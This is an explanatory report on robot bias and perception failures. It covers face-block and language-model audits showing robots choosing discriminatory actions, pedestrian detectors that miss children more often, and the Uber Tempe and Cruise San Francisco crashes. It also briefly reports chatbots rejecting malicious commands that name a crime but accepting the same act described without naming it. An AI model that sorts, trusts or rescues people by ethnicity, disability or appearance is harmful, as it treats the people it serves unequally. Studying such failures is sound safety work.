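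The 597 photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had agreed to research use and had classified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White and as female or male. The 62 commands filled the gap with job titles, colours, religions, ethnic terms, insults, and words of praise and blame. There were about 1.3 million trials in all.

Over all commands, the robot put 41.6% of the blocks with female faces in the box and 48.8% of those with male faces. Hundt and colleagues round these figures to 40% and 50% in their text, which increases the apparent gap from about seven percentage points to ten. The rate was lowest for Black women (37.5%), followed by Latina women (40.8%), Asian women (43.5%) and White women (44.5%). The rates for all four groups of men were between 46.5% and 49.1%.

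Differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of groups were statistically significant. But with so many trials, even a half-point gap can be significant, so the size of a gap matters more than its significance. Black women were more than 11 points below White men, a large gap. White and Asian men were nearly equal, so the overall ranking that Hundt and colleagues report (White, Asian, Latino, Black) doesn't fully hold among men. The simulator also reused the same photographs, only 52 of which show Asian men, so running more trials didn't add more people.

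Every block in the experiment fits the command "pack the person block", so the robot's responses to it are the clearest evidence of unequal treatment. The robot left blocks showing Black women where they were 33.5% of the time, compared with 18.3% for White men and 16.0% for Asian men.

Hundt and colleagues set the rate for White men at 100 for each command and expressed the other groups' rates relative to it, to see whether particular words brought out particular stereotypes. The "block" column shows the rates for the command that names no kind of person.

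| Face on the block | "block" | "person" | "doctor" | "homemaker" | "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 80 | 69 | 78 | 100 | 81 |
| Latina women | 87 | 73 | 80 | 97 | 81 |
| Asian women | 92 | 76 | 83 | 93 | 103 |
| White women | 96 | 79 | 84 | 92 | 89 |
| Black men | 97 | 88 | 94 | 99 | 106 |
| Latino men | 99 | 94 | 99 | 104 | 99 |
| Asian men | 104 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 94 |

The best evidence for a specific stereotype comes from the "homemaker" command. The robot passed over Black women on most commands, but on this one it chose them as often as White men, and it chose Latina women nearly as often. Both changes are statistically significant.

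The result for "criminal" has received more attention than the evidence justifies. Hundt and colleagues write that the robot chose Black men about 10% more often for this word than for "person". The rate did rise, but the p-value in their table is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is apparently for the comparison with the plain "block" command rather than with "person".

Hundt and colleagues report that when the command was "doctor", the robot picked women less often than men of the same ethnicity. The gap was even wider for "person", so whether the word "doctor" made things worse for women depends on which other command is used as the baseline.

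### What else could explain the gaps

The audit did not compare the policy with a version without CLIP, so part of the general gap could come from somewhere else. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested robot systems on grasping objects in 141 colours and from many camera angles, with no people involved, and success varied widely with both. The systems did best with strongly saturated colours, which Liu and colleagues attribute to preferences inherited from the underlying vision-language models (models that process images and text together). A policy that responds to colour or contrast might therefore favour some faces over others for reasons unrelated to what web captions say about the people.

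This could explain some of the gap on "block" or "person", but it can't easily explain the shift on "homemaker", because the faces came from the same set of photographs and only the word in the command changed. The demonstrations are also an unlikely source, since they involved household objects and would hardly have taught the policy who looks like a homemaker. CLIP is the most plausible source of that shift.

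The results are also limited in scope. Hundt and colleagues tested one method, and only in simulation, because CLIP's documentation ruled out deployment and, in the safety practice they follow, a system that fails in simulation doesn't go on to physical tests. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to build something, but the simulated results don't establish how often a physical arm would fail in a real room, where lighting and angles vary and people move. The racial categories are also American and broad ("Asian" covers both India and Japan), the database offered only two sexes, and the audit left out disability.

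Hundt and colleagues suggest that such a gap could lead a toy robot to pick the White doll more often when a child asks for the doctor doll. A warehouse robot might also fail more often with hair products that show Black women on the packaging, so workers would have to handle them by hand and the seller would pay more.

### Commands with no right answer

Hundt and colleagues hold that a robot told to "pack the criminal block in the brown box" should refuse, and that it fails whichever block it picks. A photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime, so any choice is physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from appearance. The same holds for flattering words. A robot asked for the "good" person has no basis for choosing, and picking one unjustly favors them over the other.

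They therefore measured how often the robot went through a whole trial without acting on such a command. CLIPort did so in 33% of trials. A robot with its emergency stop pressed would do so in 100%, because it can't move. Hundt and colleagues make the comparison to show that the usual robotics scores measure whether a robot completes its tasks, but not whether it should have attempted them.

The 33% is hard to interpret as refusal, though, because a policy that can't find a good match also leaves the blocks alone, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from declining the request. The definition is also very wide, covering every command in the audit except the plain "block" and one with the description left blank. It includes "pack the person block", although both blocks qualify, and "pack the blue block", although the researchers had put random colours behind the faces and one of them might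 have been blue.

As a result, the two measures can give opposite results for the same behaviour. A robot that leaves a Black woman's block on the table discriminates against her under the first measure but contributes to a successful refusal under the second. A designer has to decide which commands have a right answer before choosing what to measure. Every block should go in the box when the command is "person", and none should when it is "criminal".

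### Language models that choose the action

Many later robots use a large language model, a system that predicts how a text continues, to decide what to do. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested a common way of doing this, known as SayCan. Developers give the robot a list of possible actions, each with a short description l. A text called the prompt, i, sets out the task and the situation. The language model computes p(l | i), the probability that it would continue the prompt with that description, and the robot takes the most probable one:

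l* = argmax over l of p(l | i)

The full SayCan method also multiplies each probability by the robot's chance of completing the action. Azeem and colleagues assumed that the robot could complete every action, so that only the language model's probabilities affected the results.

One of their tasks is deciding how far to stand from someone. The prompt lists the options CLOSE, MODERATE and FAR, then starts a sentence about interacting with "a German person" and stops just before the distance. If the model gave the options probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 (invented figures), the robot would stand at a moderate distance. The researchers then replaced "German" with dozens of other descriptions and kept the rest of the prompt the same, so any change in the answer came from the description. In a variant about the distance the person would prefer, GPT-3.5 chose FAR only for an autistic person, and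 Mistral 7B chose it for atheists and Jewish people.

The discrimination tests covered only two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B v0.1, a small open model. Both are now old, and nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests because OpenAI has withdrawn the access they needed. The table gives the main results for a security robot, a rescue robot, and a factory robot deciding how far to trust a co-worker.

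| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | "Gypsy", blind, "mute" and paralysed people | Black, Brown and African American people; nonspeaking and "mute" people; several nationalities, mostly from the Global South |
| High security risk | Close to zero for nearly everyone, but about 0.5 for Iraqis | About 0.4 on average, and 0.7 or more for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people |
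| Low rescue priority | White, atheist, able-bodied and cisgender people | About 0.4 on average, and 0.5 or more for groups including White, American, Indian, Kenyan and able-bodied people |

The argmax rule, which selects the most probable option, can turn a small difference in probability into a large difference in behaviour. Mistral gave "low trust" a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone. With three options, 0.35 may or may not be the highest probability, and "low" ranked first for Black people but not for most other groups. A factory robot would then have discounted one worker's commands and followed another's, although the model's scores for the two were nearly the same.

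In the rescue results, by contrast, low priority went mostly to socially dominant groups. Azeem and colleagues consider this largely positive, because disasters hit disadvantaged groups harder, though they grant that rating anyone "low" may show too little care. But a group's average vulnerability is little help in deciding which of two particular people in a flooded street to rescue first. A model that lowers someone's priority for being White or Kenyan is using the wrong information, because a rescue robot needs information about who is trapped or bleeding.

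The models' predictions also depended on the word used for a group as much as on the group itself. When asked how clean an office would be, GPT-3.5 confidently predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" occupant but not for a Romani one, although both words refer to the same people and many Romani regard the first as a slur. A robot could therefore treat the same worker differently depending on which word it had heard a colleague use.

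### Does the prompt have to mention the trait?

All these results assume that the prompt includes a description of the person. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge this and list ways the description could get there. People may tell the robot about themselves, or others may talk about them. A vision system may guess their traits from their appearance, which adds its own errors. A manager may tell the robot to take the order from "the Chinese customer". Some developers include traits on purpose, as in earlier research on robots that keep different distances depending on a person's assumed culture.

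The test prompts also make the trait unusually important, because they contain nothing else about the person. A working robot might also know that the man in front of it is carrying a tray and has just asked it to move. We can't tell from the tests whether such details would outweigh the description. The security robot also has to rate each person a low, medium or high risk, with no option for "impossible to tell". The language model can't object in its own words, because it only supplies probabilities for the listed options. The results therefore show what can happen when developers include personal traits in prompts and force a choice, but they don't show how often robots discriminate in use.

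Leaving the trait out of the text would be an easy fix only for robots that take no other input. Many current robots use vision-language models, and a camera image can reveal the trait even when the text omits it. Azeem and colleagues expected the same biases to appear when a person's identity comes from an image, but they left this for others to test.

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, come close to testing it, though without robots. They gave 20 vision-language models a photograph of a face with a note such as "I've attached my photo", then asked them to write a story about an imaginary character, explain a technical term or answer exam questions. None of these tasks had anything to do with the person's appearance, so an unbiased model should produce the same mix of results whoever is in the photograph.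 They measured the departure from this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions, and reported it on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 100.

All 20 models showed some bias. In the stories, the models more often made the main character a mechanic for men who sent a photograph and a nurse for women who did. On this task GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race, lower than most of the other models. The open-source model InternVL3.5-14B had the worst gender score, 48.0. Average scores fell steeply as the tasks gave the models less freedom, from 27.2 for stories to 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exam questions. The smallest scores should be read with caution, because the measure can't go below zero and chance variation alone raises it slightly.

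The pattern therefore persists in models newer than those Azeem and colleagues tested, and it doesn't require a written description of the person. Most of the 20 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the study can't show how the latest ones behave. The effect on robots is also uncertain. A robot choosing from a short list of actions has about as little freedom as a model answering a multiple-choice question, which suggests a small effect. But exam questions have correct answers that lead models toward the same choice, while a robot deciding which of two hotel guests to help first has no correct answer to guide it, so even a weak association could determine whom it helps.

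### Refusing, filtering and debiasing

Training a model to refuse questions about what kind of person is in a picture can leave its stereotyped associations in place. Hirota and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 300 prompts from each of four older bias tests, which ask such questions directly. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. When the photograph was only background, neither model refused anything, and both showed bias.

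A robot should still refuse to answer "which of these people is the criminal?". But refusal helps little with "serve coffee to the guests", because the request itself is harmless and the bias would lie in whom the robot serves first. Refusals can also depend on wording. In separate tests of malicious commands, Azeem and colleagues found that chatbots rejected those that named a crime, but some accepted those that described the same act without naming it.

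Filtering can take place before training, by removing harmful images and captions, or during use, by removing personal traits from a request before it reaches the model. Filtering training data is difficult because the filter can be biased too. LAION-400M's makers, for example, sorted it with CLIP, a model that has biases of its own. Filtering requests takes less work, and Azeem and colleagues recommend it for traits that don't matter to the task, but the same trait can matter for one task and not for another. Whether a person is blind matters if the robot needs help looking for a lost key, but usually not if it needs help cooking dinner. GPT-3.5 didn't make this distinction well. The probability it gave to asking a nondisabled person for help was higher than for a disabled person by an average of 0.98 for carrying a heavy box, and still by 0.67 for cooking. A filter that deleted every mention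 of disability would stop this, but the robot would then also expect a wheelchair user to walk down stairs.

Debiasing means changing the model or its output to shrink differences between groups. Hundt and colleagues argue that this will not be enough, for two main reasons. The first is that some commands have no right answer. A debiased robot that put Black and White men in the "criminal" box equally often would still be sorting people into criminals and others by their faces. This argument is convincing for "criminal" and "good", but much less so for "person", where the robot should treat groups equally and closing the gap would be a real improvement.

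Their second reason applies to every kind of command. A model that accepts any image and any sentence can fail in more ways than anyone can list, so after each repair there will be another word or group that nobody checked. A robot that passed all 62 commands might fail on the next one. Hirota and colleagues found independent evidence for this. Across their 20 models, bias on one task was at most weakly correlated with bias on another (−0.11 to 0.21), so a model that does well on exam questions may still be biased in stories. Larger models were not reliably fairer either, and among the open-source models, racial bias in stories rose with size.

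The commercial models scored better on average than the open-source ones, at 19.0 against 29.3 for stories, where lower is better. Hirota and colleagues hypothesize that continuous monitoring and repair after release may help, but the companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to separate the possible causes. Safety training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the Gemma 3 models had some and often did worse than models whose makers reported none.

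Bias can also be reduced in the robot's own software. Liu and colleagues added a step that matches the command to what is visible before the robot acts, and in one system this cut the bias from colours and camera angles by about 54.5%. It is unclear whether a similar step would help with faces, because a camera image can show which object is "the red cube" but often can't show which person is "the doctor".

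Developers could instead let the robot do less. Azeem and colleagues suggest approving robots only for the specific tasks and settings in which someone has tested them. Hundt and colleagues want developers to restrict inputs to a range that auditors can cover, and to pause or abandon a project that fails. The care robot, for example, could accept a dozen fixed commands and identify the man by a wristband or by asking his name aloud, instead of looking for someone who resembles a patient. Testers could then try every command with a wide range of residents and visitors. But the robot would lose the flexibility for which developers adopted pretrained models, since nobody could tell it to take a glass of water to the lady by the window.

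## Robots that detect some people less reliably than others

Stereotyped choices affect people the robot has already detected, but a robot can also fail someone earlier, when its software checks whether anyone is there. The care robot that looks into an occupied room, detects nobody and leaves has this fault, as does a self-driving car that detects an adult on a crossing but not the child beside them.

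### How a detector misses someone

A person detector is a neural network that proposes many rectangular regions of a camera image, known as boxes, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a person. The software drops every box that scores below a threshold and passes the rest to the part of the robot that plans its path. Testers compare these boxes with ones that people have drawn by hand, and they usually count a person as found if the two boxes overlap by at least half:

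overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

miss rate = people missed / all people in the test

Engineers normally set one threshold for everybody, even though typical scores can differ between groups. In an invented example, adults score 0.70 on average and children 0.55, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 9% of adults and 37% of children. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces these figures to under 1% and 5%, but the detector then mistakes more shadows and coat stands for people, and the resulting needless stops make the robot less useful.

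Real detectors show the same effect. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Raising the threshold of one detector, F2DNet, from 0.25 to 0.75 increased its overall miss rate from 11.4% to 39.5%. F2DNet missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, and raising the threshold widened that gap from 2.9 to 10.8 percentage points.

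Scores can be lower for one group for several reasons. Training reduces the network's total error, so a group with a third as many pictures as another has roughly a third as much influence on the result. A small body covers fewer pixels. Poor light reduces the contrast between a person and the background, and can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in daylight. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. In an early version of their results, the detector ALFNet missed about 25% of both men and women in daylight, but 57% of men and 63% of women at night.

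### Children

The most consistent gap in these audits is between children and adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) labelled the people in the INRIA test set, a collection of urban photographs, by age and sex, and compared the published results of 33 detection methods. Twenty-seven of the methods, including all of the 24 best, missed children more often than adults. For those 24, the miss rate for children was on average about 7 percentage points higher than for adults, or 1.4 times as high. Across all 33 methods, the miss rate for women was about one percentage point higher than for men, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

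The test was small, though. Only about 41 of its 589 boxes (7%) showed children, so missing one more child raises a method's miss rate for children by over two percentage points. All 33 methods were also tested on the same photographs, so a few awkward ones could have shifted most of the results in the same direction. Only two of the methods were deep neural networks, the type that robots now generally use.

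Li and colleagues had data on 591 children and 19,524 adults. In the later version of their study, the eight detectors missed an average of 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The table shows results for four of the detectors, with adult rates based on a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed (%) | Children missed (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 5.0 |
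| YOLOX | 12.7 | 42.5 | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| MGAN | 33.2 | 46.5 | 13.3 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.4 | 61.3 | 16.9 | 1.4 |

A buyer who looked only for the smallest gap would choose MGAN, which misses nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. Brandão similarly noticed that the most accurate method in his own data had one of the more lopsided results, missing children almost twice as often as adults, yet still found more children than the runner-up. Gaps between groups are therefore useful only alongside the miss rates.

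Size probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children and undetected pedestrians both tended to be small. But Brandão found a gap even though he tested only people who were near the camera and mostly in full view. He suggests that children's more varied postures may make them harder to detect, and that children are scarce in training photographs, partly because many are in school when photographers are out.

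Li and colleagues checked whether the gap in detection between adults and children arose because their test data contained more adults than children. They cut the number of adults to as little as a fifth of the original, and the gap hardly changed. This shows that the comparison was sound, but they changed only the test data, so it doesn't show whether including more children in the training data would narrow the gap.

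More recent work has not overturned the finding, but it adds few measurements. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 as confirming that children are harder to detect than adults.

### Why the audits disagree about skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) reported that standard detectors were worse at spotting pedestrians with darker skin. They took pedestrians from BDD100K, a set of American driving images, and grouped them as lighter- or darker-skinned using the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors devised to predict how easily skin burns. They tested eight ready-made detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians.

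They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and reports fewer false ones. When they required the detector's box to overlap the labeled one by 75%, the detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter skin and 55.9 for darker skin. At the usual 50%, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. Misplacing a box is a different failure from missing a person, though it can still matter to a car that passes close by.

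Even the gap under the strict measure is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculate that, with only 100 people in the darker group, a detector's score for that group could be off by as much as 17 points. Confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. However, the gap recurred across models and remained when they left out partly hidden people, which supports their finding. The gap reversed at night, but only 15 people in the night images had darker skin. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study as evidence of lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light, but the original table shows the opposite.

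Li and colleagues first reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often on average. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of that gap, and each reportedly missed exactly 38.78% of the darker-skinned group. Two different designs are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so a processing error seems a better explanation than skin tone. In the later version, the average gap is 0.44 points, and in dry weather YOLOX misses 4.2% of lighter-skinned and 3.5% of darker-skinned people. Li and colleagues count a 50% overlap as a detection and took their skin-tone labels from the same driving images, so their corrected result agrees with Wilson and colleagues' result at 50%.

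*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports similar results for a newer detector, YOLO11, on two sets of photographs. The detector found, on average, about 82% to 83% of the people in each group, and the small differences between groups in one set were reversed in the other.

In *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a YOLOv5 face detector detected Black faces least reliably. It found 83.5% of them when its training data contained no Black faces, 85.7% when the data left out Asian faces instead, and 86.5% when it left out Indian faces. Its rates for the other groups were about 89% to 92% in all three tests. Including Black faces in the training data therefore raised their detection rate by only two or three percentage points. These results may differ from those for whole-body detectors because a whole-body detector can use outline and clothing, while a face detector relies mostly on skin and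 its contrast. A social robot that finds people by their faces could therefore treat them less equally than a car that detects whole bodies.

### Posture, movement and speech

Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared how often detectors missed people by their pose and which body parts were hidden, rather than by who they were. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and a car's camera usually captures someone crossing the road from the side. Hiding a joint in the lower body, such as a knee, raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for an eye, ear or nose. The study used street scenes, but this result suggests that a robot may also have trouble detecting a man with a blanket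 over his legs.

The detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though straight arms were three times as common in the images, so rarity in the data doesn't explain all of the differences in detection.

A robot may also detect someone but predict their movement badly. Some wheelchair users push themselves backwards with their feet. If such a person backs towards a robot that predicts people will travel in the direction they face, it will predict that she is moving away. At one metre per second, she will be four metres from her predicted position after two seconds. Testing only for missed people would not reveal this fault, because the robot detected her.

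Detectors also confuse mobility aids, which could help a robot predict unusual movement. *PMMA* (2026) presents a dataset of people with mobility aids. In its tests, detectors had the most trouble recognizing cane users, probably because canes are thin, and often mistook them for pedestrians without an aid. They also confused wheelchair users with people using walkers. A robot that mistakes a cane user for a pedestrian without an aid still detects a person, but it may predict that they will clear its path sooner than they can.

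Speech recognition can fail people in much the same way. The software picks the words that best fit both the sound and the usual patterns of the language, and if its training recordings contained few speakers with a certain accent, the right words may score too low. The standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

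If a man says "don't bring the tablet" and the robot registers "bring the tablet", it has missed one word in four, an error rate of 25%. Missing "the" would give the same error rate but do no harm. An audit should therefore also count how often the robot carries out the wrong command, separately for each group of speakers.

### From one missed frame to a collision

The audits test detectors on single images, but a moving robot receives many images per second. Suppose its detector misses 20% of one group and 30% of another in each frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a person three frames in a row is 0.2³ = 0.8% for the first group and 0.3³ = 2.7% for the second. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 2, but people in the second group go from being 1.5 times as likely to be missed to more than three times as likely.

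Misses are rarely independent, because whatever hid the person in one frame is usually still there in the next. If the errors repeat exactly, the rates of missing a person in all three frames stay at 20% and 30%. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the rates are 16.2% and 24.3%. At ten frames per second, three frames last 0.3 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about four metres in that time. Asking a speaker to repeat a command has the same weakness, because the speaker's accent does not change.

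Some robots brake only after several detections in a row, to avoid stopping for shadows. This rule can widen the difference between groups. If a robot detects people in the first group in 80% of frames and people in the second in 70%, with independent errors in each frame, and must detect someone three times in a row before braking, it would react within the first three frames to 51% of the first group (0.8³) but only 34% of the second (0.7³).

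As Brandão notes, a car also gets closer to a pedestrian from frame to frame, which may improve its chance of detecting them. This should help most when people are hard to detect because they look small, and may help less when the problem is their posture. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests using only people who appeared large in the image, the average gap for leg position changed by about a tenth of a point. So single-frame miss rates can't be treated as collision rates. Testers would need video of a car approaching the same person, and would need to count errors over the whole approach.

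### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to collect more pictures of the people a detector misses, but pictures of children are hard to collect. Street images that show recognisable people raise privacy problems, and some countries may restrict photographing children.

Engineers can also give some existing pictures more weight in training. Wilson and colleagues counted errors on darker-skinned pedestrians three times as heavily. Under the strict overlap measure, the score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned ones, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

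Further training on pedestrian images can also narrow one detection gap while widening another, which a test of only the first gap would miss. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave a general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, extra training on street scenes. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap for leg position fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

Other sensors depend less on appearance. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, so it can register an obstacle even if the camera software doesn't recognise a person. It adds cost and more data to process, and a small body still returns fewer laser points than a large one. Brandão warns that lidar data can be unbalanced as well.

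Reporting errors by group costs less than new sensors, but somebody has to label the people in the test images, and the labels are guesses from appearance. Wilson and colleagues found that the same person labelled small images inconsistently, so they kept only large ones. Li and colleagues also left out small and heavily hidden pedestrians, and they didn't label disability because they thought it was too hard to judge from a car's camera. The published figures therefore leave out many of the people a robot is most likely to miss. A care home could get better data by testing the robot with willing residents, including some in wheelchairs and some in bed.

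### Learning and relearning in robot navigation

A robot that detects everyone equally well may still treat them unequally as it moves, cutting across some people's paths more often or leaving them less room. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) argue in *From Learning to Relearning* that robots which learn to navigate by imitating people can pick up discriminatory habits along with polite ones. They add that testing beforehand can't cover every case, because what counts as fair also depends on how the people around the robot will act.

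The proposed approach has two stages. In the learning stage, during development, engineers train the robot to follow social conventions, such as respect for personal space, through built-in constraints or human demonstrations. In the relearning stage, which continues while the robot is in use, a separate mechanism checks its movement decisions for systematic bias, gives an early warning and updates the navigation model. For example, if a hospital robot made patients with walking frames give way far more often than other patients, the mechanism should detect the pattern and change how the robot chooses its path. The mechanism could also help a robot adapt to a place with different customs.

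The mechanism needs a definition of unfair movement, and Hurtado and colleagues acknowledge that learned navigation has no standard one. Keeping the same distance from everyone could be wrong if a person with poor balance needs more space. The robot would also have to record which group each person seems to belong to, which raises the labelling and privacy problems again.

A robot also can't count how often it cut off people its detector missed, so its records may undercount these incidents most for the people it detects least reliably. The relearning stage would need independent evidence, such as lidar readings of an obstacle where the camera software found nobody, or complaints from people the robot nearly hit.

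## Misreading what the sensors report

A robot can detect a person in time, measure her position correctly and still hit her, because its software is wrong about what she is, what she will do next or what has just happened to her. This differs from the failure of a poor detector, which leaves the robot with no sign that anyone is there.

### From readings to a belief

In a self-driving car, the perception software groups sensor readings into objects, matches each object to one it detected a moment earlier (tracking), labels it (classification) and predicts where it will go. The planning software then chooses a route that avoids the predicted positions. If the label is wrong, the prediction is likely to be wrong too, and the car will plan its route around the wrong positions.

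Engineers often represent a robot's belief as a probability for each possible situation and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(situation | reading) = P(reading | situation) × P(situation) / P(reading)

Suppose the care robot finds the elderly man on the sofa, motionless, with his eyes closed. Based on earlier mornings, its software starts with a probability of 98% for a nap and 2% for a collapse (invented figures). Both would produce the same camera image, so the image doesn't change these probabilities. Even though the camera has worked perfectly, a robot that acts only on the more probable situation will leave him alone, including every time he has collapsed.

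Some robots stop learning before they leave the factory. If one of these misreads the man, it will keep misreading him in the same way, and so will every other robot with the same software, until the maker changes it. A robot that keeps learning in use can also retain a mistake. If it leaves the man on the sofa and detects no bad result, it may count the visit as a success and leave sooner next time. The robot that took the man's irritable wave as a wish to be left alone made this kind of lasting mistake. An investigator has to know which kind of robot is involved, because installing corrected software may not undo what a robot has learned in use.

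In two well-documented collisions, the car's software seems not to have changed while the car was on the road. Neither investigation describes a car that changed its own behaviour between trips.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), details the last seconds before the crash.

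The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system recorded no sensor failure. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when the system first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
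| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Calculating velocity takes at least two positions, so when the software had only one, it relied instead on a typical goal for whatever the label named. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually travel along it, so when one of those labels lasted long enough, the software predicted that Herzberg would continue up the left lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

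None of these predictions showed Herzberg crossing the road, although she was crossing it the whole time. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about six metres in the time between the first and last rows of the table. Even the final prediction put her in the car's path only because she had already walked into its lane. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

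The car planned to steer around Herzberg to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds it no longer had room, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but no alert told the operator to do so. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. As designed, it sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. It hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

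Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres under the same limits. The misread path therefore contributed more to Herzberg's death than the pause did.

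Harder braking might still have saved Herzberg. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk across the road, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensor performance.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. She looked down towards her personal phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber had relied on one person to catch the mistakes of an unfinished system on public roads, and the NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing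 factors.

Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that it estimated the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The original fault therefore combined a problem of interpretation, because the sensor data was hard to classify, with a design decision to discard the object's history. Engineers could reverse that decision without training the system further on pedestrians.

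### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and an account of its dealings with regulators from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline, counted here from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

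- 7.9 seconds before: The woman steps into a crosswalk against the signal. The car's software predicts that she will clear its lane in time, and the car keeps accelerating.
- 2.9 seconds before: She has stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way. A human-driven Nissan hits her there.
- 2.0 seconds before: The Cruise car's software loses track of her, and from then on identifies her only intermittently.
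- 0.8 seconds before: The impact has thrown her into the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the command comes about half a second later.
- 0 seconds: The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact. A front wheel then runs over her.
- 1.8 seconds after: The car stops. About a twentieth of a second later it moves off to pull over.
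- 8.8 seconds after: The car comes to rest. It has dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The woman survived with severe injuries. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent found behind the second movement. The software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Together, these errors led the car to continue when it should have made an emergency stop.

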